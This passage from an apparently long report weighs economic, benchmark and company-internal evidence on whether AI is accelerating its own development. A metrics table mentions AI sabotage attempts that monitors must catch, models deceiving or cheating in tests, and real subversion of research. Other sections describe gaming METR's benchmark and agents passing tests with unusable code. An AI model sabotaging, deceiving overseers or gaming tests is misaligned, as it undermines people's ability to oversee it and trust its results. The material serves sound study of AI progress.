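The recovery of computer equipment is the clearest reversal. The Stanford lab objects to the capital-to-output test, so Nordhaus's negative result on that test may not count against a singularity.

The two positive results led Nordhaus to put the singularity about a century away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at roughly the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and at the recent pace the American share would reach 80% around 2100. This is a straight-line projection, so it cannot account for a change of trend. The model also leaves out the feedback that defines an intelligence explosion. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes.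 AI that sped up its own development would raise the 10% figure, and the history of capital's income share is little help in predicting when that might start.

The Stanford lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation" in its update of 1 July 2026. It rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The "strong" label is misleading because the lab compares each indicator with simulations in which its trend went flat in 2010, so an indicator can earn the top rating by continuing to rise at its old pace. Both indicators have done this, which shows a long shift towards capital but not an acceleration.

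Productivity is more disputed. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He said it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent gains resemble those of 2009, when employers cut labour faster than output fell, rather than those of the late 1990s, when output grew faster.

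AI may not have been used enough to explain much of the rise. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, only 5.7% of work hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. If it made people 25% more productive in those hours, total productivity would be about 1.4% higher. That roughly equals the extra growth in 2025, but the gain would have built up over several years. The share of work hours involving generative AI has probably risen since.

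### Growth modes and output doublings

Some criteria measure only how fast the economy grows, whatever the cause. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three phases of exponential growth. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each phase was more than 100 times as fast as in the one before, and another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

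This is a large conclusion to draw from so few transitions, and much of the data is guesswork about prehistoric populations. The model is especially poor at timing. Its estimate of when industry overtakes farming as the larger contributor is 2020 when fitted to the full data, but 2060 when fitted only to data up to 1900. World output still grows at about 3% a year, which implies a doubling time of 23 years, far longer than 6.3 years.

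Under Hanson's model, economic statistics would also give very little warning. In one illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the rate by 6% over its previous level. Taken literally, that increase would turn 4% growth into 4.24%, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary good year. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

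Signs could also appear in individual sectors. Under the model, a new mode should exist as a small, fast-growing sector before it affects total growth. Hanson adds that such sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy, so fast growth in one sector is at most a reason to keep watching it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that counts an AI takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. AI Impacts, a research group, has compared the test with economic history.

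A reply to the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case where AI can replace humans at everything, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table extends that case to faster AI growth, with human output held constant.

| Year | Growth of total output if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first doubling year | 2% | 0.6% |
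| Three years before | 7% | 2% |
| Two years before | 20% | 9% |
| One year before | 50% | 33% |
| First doubling year | 100% | 100% |

With tripling, output grows by 98% over the first four years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. With quadrupling, output grows by only 50%, so the takeoff counts as fast, although AI progressed smoothly in both cases.

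Nobody can apply the full test until the one-year doubling is over, so it can help classify a takeoff but not warn of one. World growth of 9% or 20% would be a more useful warning, because it would be hard to miss and would appear about two years before the doubling year began. Compiling the figures would take up some of that time. An intelligence explosion would leave less time, because AI output would not keep growing at a constant rate.

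### Investment and market prices

Companies build data centres before they earn anything from them, so investment should change before output does. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
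| Relative to US gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The 2026 forecast is well above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which was about 1.5% of GDP. The ratio is approximate because it divides the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, and that spending includes warehouses and offices. If none of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the same amount of non-AI spending continued each year, AI investment would be about 1.9% of GDP in 2026, but it would have grown about 2.7-fold in a year instead of doubling.

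Wachter and Wachter treat this spending as evidence of what companies expect. To justify the investment projected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. The argument depends on the companies being right on average. Telecommunications companies also had high expectations, and a shared mistake about future profits would produce the same spending as a correct forecast. Companies could spend this much in either case without AI having improved itself.

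Investment can create a false signal in GDP. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American output over the year to the end of 2025. That contribution comes from building and equipping data centres, and would be the same if the machines turned out to be useless.

Financial markets react faster than any statistical agency. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so expectations of explosive growth should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). The Stanford lab classed these rates as mild evidence in July, after rating them neutral in an earlier edition of its tracker. The effect might be too small to identify. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because greater uncertainty about the future leads people to save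 as a precaution.

The rental price of AI chips is a more direct measure. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it should rise towards the value of the work AI can do on a chip. The price had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose 30% in four months. More capable AI or a chip shortage during a building boom could explain the rise.

### Revenue of AI companies

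Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in August, combines the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Period | Combined annualised revenue | Growth per year | Implied doubling time |
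|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 4.1 months |

These are the shrinking doubling times that an accelerating process should produce. But growth may already have slowed within 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first three months, and the next doubling took about four months. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this comparison literally.

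They also calculate, "very naively", that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it is useful because it shows that within those six years, either AI revenue growth will slow or the economy will change beyond recognition.

Part of the acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of two companies that grow at different rates. Todd noted in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company accelerated. But Anthropic also accelerated, more than tripling its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

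Another problem is that AI companies count revenue differently. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic uses gross accounting for sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

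The choice between gross and net revenue distorts the growth trend when the share of sales made through partners changes. If that share were constant, the choice would affect only the level of revenue. Suppose a company sells $10 billion directly and $10 billion through partners, who pass on 20% of their sales to the company. The next year, direct sales stay the same and partner sales reach $30 billion. Gross revenue doubles, from $20 billion to $40 billion, while net revenue rises by a third, from $12 billion to $16 billion.

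Adding the two companies' revenues together makes this worse. If customers moved $10 billion of cloud purchases from a company that records 20% of them as revenue to one that records all of them, combined revenue would rise by $8 billion although customers spent no more. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, so some of the growth in Epoch's total may be of this kind.

OpenAI's revenue figures show how easily a false acceleration can arise. Its annualised revenue reportedly passed $40 billion in mid-August. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, which would imply a doubling time of under two months. That figure came from trying to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method. The corrected figure in October was $50 billion, which implies a doubling time of nearly five months. Even the August figure was not fully comparable. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's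 own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April.

OpenAI told investors in October that it expected its revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it ended November at $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Two flat months at one company weaken any argument that extends the growth of early 2026 into the future, but they don't show that AI progress has stalled, since insiders attribute them largely to the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

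### What monetary figures leave out

AI companies do not sell the AI labour they use for their own research, so the activity most relevant to an intelligence explosion earns no revenue. National accounts generally value in-house research by what it costs. If an AI system did the work of 100 researchers for the price of one, the accounts would record roughly one researcher's worth of output. A company that moved chips from paying customers to its own research would report lower revenue while the feedback from AI to AI research was getting stronger.

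The Stanford lab's current indicators also exclude the benefits of free AI use. Someone who gets good medical or legal advice from a free chatbot may benefit greatly without adding anything to GDP. The lab hopes to cover such gains through a separate project called GDP-B.

Falling prices can hide growth in how much people use. If the price of a task drops by 90% and people buy ten times as much of it, revenue stays the same. Statistics on real output correct for price changes, but large improvements can still have little effect on them. Suppose spending is initially split evenly between things that AI can make cheaper and things that it cannot, and people always buy the two in the same relative quantities. If the first group becomes ten times cheaper, people can afford 1.8 times as much of everything. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, they can afford 2.0 times as much, so the further thousandfold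 improvement raises real output by only about 10%.

These statistics also lag behind events. The Stanford lab averages each indicator over a year to reduce noise, so a sudden jump takes many months to register fully. Agencies also revise their first estimates later. In the software explosion described earlier, progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months. Brynjolfsson's "several more periods" of productivity data could take longer than that to arrive.

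### Whether the economy is the right thing to watch

Defenders of economic measures can reply that broad economic change is what would make an explosion important. The Stanford lab chose direct measures of economic impact because a transformation should ultimately become visible there. The history of computing supports this choice, since anyone who had treated the falling cost of computation as a sign of imminent explosive growth would have raised a false alarm in every decade since the 1940s.

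Nordhaus also thinks that the replacement of human labour is far off and "will flash warning signals", leaving time to prepare. The forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputes this. It argues that AI capabilities may take years to speed up growth, because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Some dangerous uses of AI could need much less time. For example, a system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to automate ordinary jobs, but a political faction might find it worth the money.

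The post compares this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth only picked up strongly around 1850. One historical parallel cannot show that AI would follow the same order, and the post accepts that growth might come first. Rapidly rising revenue is some evidence of this, since customers are already paying for AI that falls well short of replacing them. But a government that waited for growth of 20% a year would be relying on growth coming first.

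## Trends in AI capability scores

Test scores should give an earlier signal than economic statistics, because they can change as soon as a new model comes out, while economic statistics reflect AI only after people use it. Most of the long series built from test scores became steeper in or after 2024. Estimates of how much steeper vary widely with the choice of tasks, scale and starting date.

### How METR measures time horizons

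METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. People often misread the time horizon as how long the system can work alone, a mistake that Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, corrected in a note for METR (2026). AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

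METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI system then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

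*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *s* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an *s* of 0.6. The curve gives it an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is 71 minutes. If *s* were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

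The curve also averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to three or four

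In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update gives several doubling times, depending on when the trend starts and which tasks are included.

| Start of trend | Doubling time with the original 170 tasks | Doubling time with the 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
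| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year. At 89 days, it grows about 17-fold.

METR's new tasks account for a small part of the difference. They lowered the estimate for a November 2023 GPT-4 model from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. But most of the acceleration also appears on the original tasks alone, where the doubling time fell from 196 to 109 days.

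The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it used little of their computing power. On this view, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large part of that computing power. According to a comment under the post, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lies on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2 on a logarithmic chart. If so, this more demanding measure showed no further acceleration, even though the jump in the 50% horizon attracted a lot of attention.

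### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for just five of those 31. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest in the data, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

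METR's highest estimate in March 2026 was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Understanding AI). Alexander Barry (METR, 2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change that estimate.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Limit all task lengths to 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
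| Use a different curve | as low as about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The third row is odd because a better record lowers the model's score. Without the occasional failures on very easy tasks, the curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% sooner.

Errors in the human times probably push the estimates for the best models upwards too. Barry found that four fifths of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's typical time. With this much noise, many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are shorter than recorded.

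Thin data had also been a problem earlier. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took one to four hours, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were getting harder to measure. The series therefore became less precise just when a change in its slope would have been most informative.

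### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is useful only while models get some of its questions right and others wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by stitching many benchmarks together, as Epoch AI puts it, in much the way that examiners might compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results through the formula

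expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch can place a model on the scale even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks, provided other models' scores link those benchmarks to the rest. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also shows how a benchmark saturates. If a model's capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 1, the model scores 50%, and a successor two units more capable scores 88%. If the first model instead starts three units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 99%, a gain that a few faulty questions could hide. An index made of many benchmarks avoids saturation only as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

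Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and July's strongest models scored slightly lower.

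Between October 2025 and June 2026, the best score rose 12 points, or about 18 points a year. This might be a second acceleration, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well that curve predicted later scores. A pair of straight lines best predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. One line was for ordinary models and the other, two to three times as steep, was for reasoning models. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to determine which is right.

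Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once, when companies adopted a new training method, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

### What a straight line means

A linear trend on the ECI need not be linear on other scales. Three models from METR's January update also have ECI scores, which allows a rough conversion between the two measures.

| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | ECI points per doubling of the horizon since the previous row |
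|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 126.0 | 3.6 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 150.0 | 320 minutes | 3.4 |

Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to three or four ECI points. At 3.7 points per doubling, a gain of 6 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months, and 14 points a year to about three months. These doubling times are close to METR's figures before and after the acceleration. The ECI therefore behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon, so exponential growth in the horizon appears as a constant number of points per year.

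Taking a logarithm can hide acceleration altogether. In this invented series, each number is the square of the one before:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantity | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Its logarithm (base 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| The logarithm of that logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The original quantity grows faster than any exponential. Its logarithm still curves upwards, so a chart like METR's would show the acceleration. The same process would look steady on an index that behaved like the bottom row.

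Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. On the Celsius scale, one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark may mean a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, which must be known to make any statement about acceleration.

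The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, by 90% and 40% respectively, according to an earlier fit by Epoch AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad speedup than it might seem, because both rely heavily on programming and other technical problems. If reasoning models were unusually good at such test-like problems, both measures would speed up at the same time even if other abilities kept improving at their old pace.

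### Where the new trend begins

Estimates of acceleration usually come from fitting one line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it. Anthropic did this when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with its own version of the ECI that included some internal benchmarks.

| Start of the new trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
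| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier slope is nearly the same in both rows. The later slope more than doubles because the second line covers only 61 days and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the score rose about eight points in those 61 days, a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32.

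Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large model rather than the start of a faster trend, and it takes more data points to distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) later redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index with a separate jump for the Mythos models and found that a slope only 1.63 times as steep fitted the remaining data quite well.

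Anthropic also said the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't check this claim because the company withheld the details. If it is true, even the 4.28-fold figure would not be evidence of AI improving itself.

Estimates of acceleration based on Epoch's public scores depend just as much on the starting point. Anthropic's best score rose at about 22 points a year between September 2025 and June 2026. That is 2.6 times the rate of the preceding seven months but only 1.7 times the average rate since February 2024, because the company had also made rapid progress in 2024.

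### Pretraining loss

Before a language model learns to answer questions, its developer trains it to predict text. The score for this stage, the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words.

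In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and would not cross a limit until they had improved their understanding and monitoring of AI to a specified degree.

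Among these series, pretraining loss shows the sharpest acceleration in the published figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI calculates the loss with natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct prediction rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

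Either AI-driven research or a backlog of unused human research could produce such a break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Six months at the new rate bring as much progress as three and a half years at the old one. That seems too much for a two-year backlog, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the old rate comes partly from the years when pretraining had stalled. A few more models would help distinguish the two explanations, since the faster progress would end once a backlog ran out, whereas a feedback loop should sustain it.

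Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but named three drawbacks of using it as a limit. According to the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), they are these:

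- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- Developers can shift the number through the way they set up the training or format the evaluation.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores below are on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
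|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Tracking only the loss would have missed most of the progress that came with reasoning models. The loss also can't be used to rank companies, because each company measures it on its own code.

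Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time below a limit to find better ways of training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit on perplexity but prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that developers could game the limit, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so looks poor at predicting ordinary text. They also list problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss will level off at some point even if capabilities do not.

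### Rates of discovery

Another approach is to count discoveries by people and AI systems. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

The change is clearest in cybersecurity.

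| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

These counts probably overstate the growth in important discoveries. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company Vulncheck found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

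Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from a monthly average of 368 in 2025. Because more papers may not mean more knowledge, Cunningham and Rush also checked established lists of open mathematical problems. By August, AI had helped settle one problem from Stephen Smale's 1998 list and one and a half from Ben Green's list of 100. Cunningham and Rush called this weak evidence of acceleration.

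Algorithms matter most for an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and Rush found no clear change in any of seven series on algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and only one change in its records is credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI is credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

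Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, given the many reports of AI systems that optimise code. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws. Secrecy could also explain it, since AI companies have little reason to publish a better training method. OpenAI has said that its GPT-5.6 model's work made text generation more than 15% more efficient, and Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps the public build leading language models. A public record of algorithms could therefore stay flat while progress inside the companies accelerates.

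### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A computer or an expert can check security flaws, proofs and answers to most benchmark questions fairly easily. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the check provides the reward. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Its fourth series showed no acceleration. That series is based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not trained their models for that setting. However, the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

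Even in programming, AI agents can pass a test without doing the job adequately. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

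A gap of this kind would distort the trend if it widened, but not much if it stayed constant. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tests and maintainers would accept three quarters of those solutions. Its successor passes 80%, but maintainers would accept only half of those. The score has doubled, while the share of usable solutions has risen from 30% to 40%.

AI research includes some work that is easy to check and some that isn't, so steep growth in scores on checkable tasks is evidence that AI can automate part of the feedback loop, but much weaker evidence that it can automate the rest.

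### Whether public scores show an explosion

The case for scepticism rests largely on the shape of the curves. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's line was fairly straight before and after its speed-up. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speed-ups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. People tend to attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, which happened when such agents were still poor.

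The writer Ramez Naam questioned the size of the Mythos Preview jump after using Claude Opus to convert the model's score to Epoch's public scale, which gave a less impressive result. That result is only suggestive, because at least one other score in the conversion, for Claude 3 Opus, does not match Epoch's published figure. Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes may also measure different things. Todd suspects that Anthropic's contains more programming by AI agents and that Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end, and considers the programming more relevant to a feedback loop than the mathematics.

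The main reply to the sceptics is that public data series leave out unreleased models. METR cautions that its chart does not include all of the most capable systems.

If companies released every model six months after it was ready, the public curve of capability scores would have the same shape as the internal one, six months late. A changing delay would also change the slope. If the delay grew from three months to nine over the course of a year, the models released that year would cover only six months of internal progress, and the public curve would rise half as fast as the internal one. This would happen if companies became more cautious as their models became more dangerous, and public scores could then look steady during an acceleration.

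## Company records, staff surveys and productivity trials

AI companies can measure how much of their research AI systems do and how much faster the work goes as a result, which public test scores don't show. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures of this kind in 2026, and most of them rise steeply over time. The speedup is harder to work out. Estimates of the uplift at Anthropic in spring 2026, the factor by which AI raised its researchers' output, range from about 1.5 to 4.

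### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Some measure how much of the work AI does or could do, and others concern oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and can correct it.

| Metric | How a company would compute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
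| Scores on AI research tasks | Success rate on tasks such as replicating a published paper | Real research is messier than a test |
| People and AI compared | Performance of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Sabotage tests | Percentage of deliberate sabotage attempts by an AI system that monitors catch | The setting is artificial |
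| Misalignment tests | How often a model deceives or cheats in test scenarios | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score | Misses gains in the best achievable score |
| Staff survey | Speed-up that researchers report for each kind of task | Answers are subjective |
| AI in major decisions | Survey after each decision, such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
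| Researchers' time | Software logs the share of hours spent on each activity | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI output | Share of outputs with faults, by severity and amount of human review | Companies may define a defect differently |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Undetected attempts do not count |
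| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers on each team | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
| Compute by use | FLOP spent on training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Companies may draw the categories differently |
| Capital share | Cost of computing divided by total R&D spending | Also rises with larger training runs |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Practice may differ from the rules |

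Several of these are ambiguous on their own. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If it spends another $1 billion on computing, the share rises to 80%, whether the money goes on running AI agents or on a larger training run that people designed. A breakdown of compute by use would distinguish the two cases.

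Headcount can mislead too. A company that automated most of its research might need fewer researchers, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, so headcount could stay high or grow. They also acknowledge that many of their metrics lag behind events. Test scores change earlier but only roughly predict automation in practice.

### Anthropic's three measurements

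Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

For the first topic, Anthropic sorted its research work using Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI collaborates with people. At level 4, AI leads and does most of the work, while a person sets the high-level goal, supervises and makes the final decisions. In one example of level 4, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the error report and asks for a fix. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

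吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

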